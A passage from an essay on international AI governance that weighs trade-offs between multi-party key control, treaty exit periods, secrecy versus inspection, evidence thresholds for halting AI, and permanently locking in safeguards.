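Requiring three of the five key holders to agree seems to solve most of the problem if they act independently, but all five might rely on the same mistaken intelligence or fear the same powerful country. Three governments might also take weeks to agree about a danger that develops in days. No arrangement of keys would stop someone who had built a secret data centre with ordinary chips, so dispersing power still depends on inspectors finding the hardware.

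### Conflicts that no design removes

Better design can reduce these problems, but some of the aims conflict. A treaty that countries can leave quickly is less likely to become permanent, but it gives their rivals less reason to trust them. Shortening the notice period from twelve months to four helps a government that plans to cheat as much as one that has made a mistake.

Secrecy also makes abuses harder to prevent, because auditors, courts and foreign inspectors can prevent them only if they can see how an AI system works. But everyone who is given that access is another person a spy could bribe, and if someone steals the system, far more people will be able to misuse it.

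Governments also have to decide how much evidence of danger they need before they act. If they shut down AI at every alarming sign, they will often be wrong and may lose public support for the controls, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. More research can reduce both kinds of error, but for any given amount of evidence, reducing the risk of one increases the risk of the other.

The last condition for viatopia, that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements, conflicts with keeping many futures open. After the Nazis used emergency laws to destroy German democracy, West Germany's 1949 constitution banned any amendment that would abolish democratic government or the protection of human dignity. Few people object to that lock-in today. Anyone writing a similar clause for AI would have to decide now which principles deserve permanent protection, and if they chose badly, later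 generations would have no lawful way to correct the mistake.
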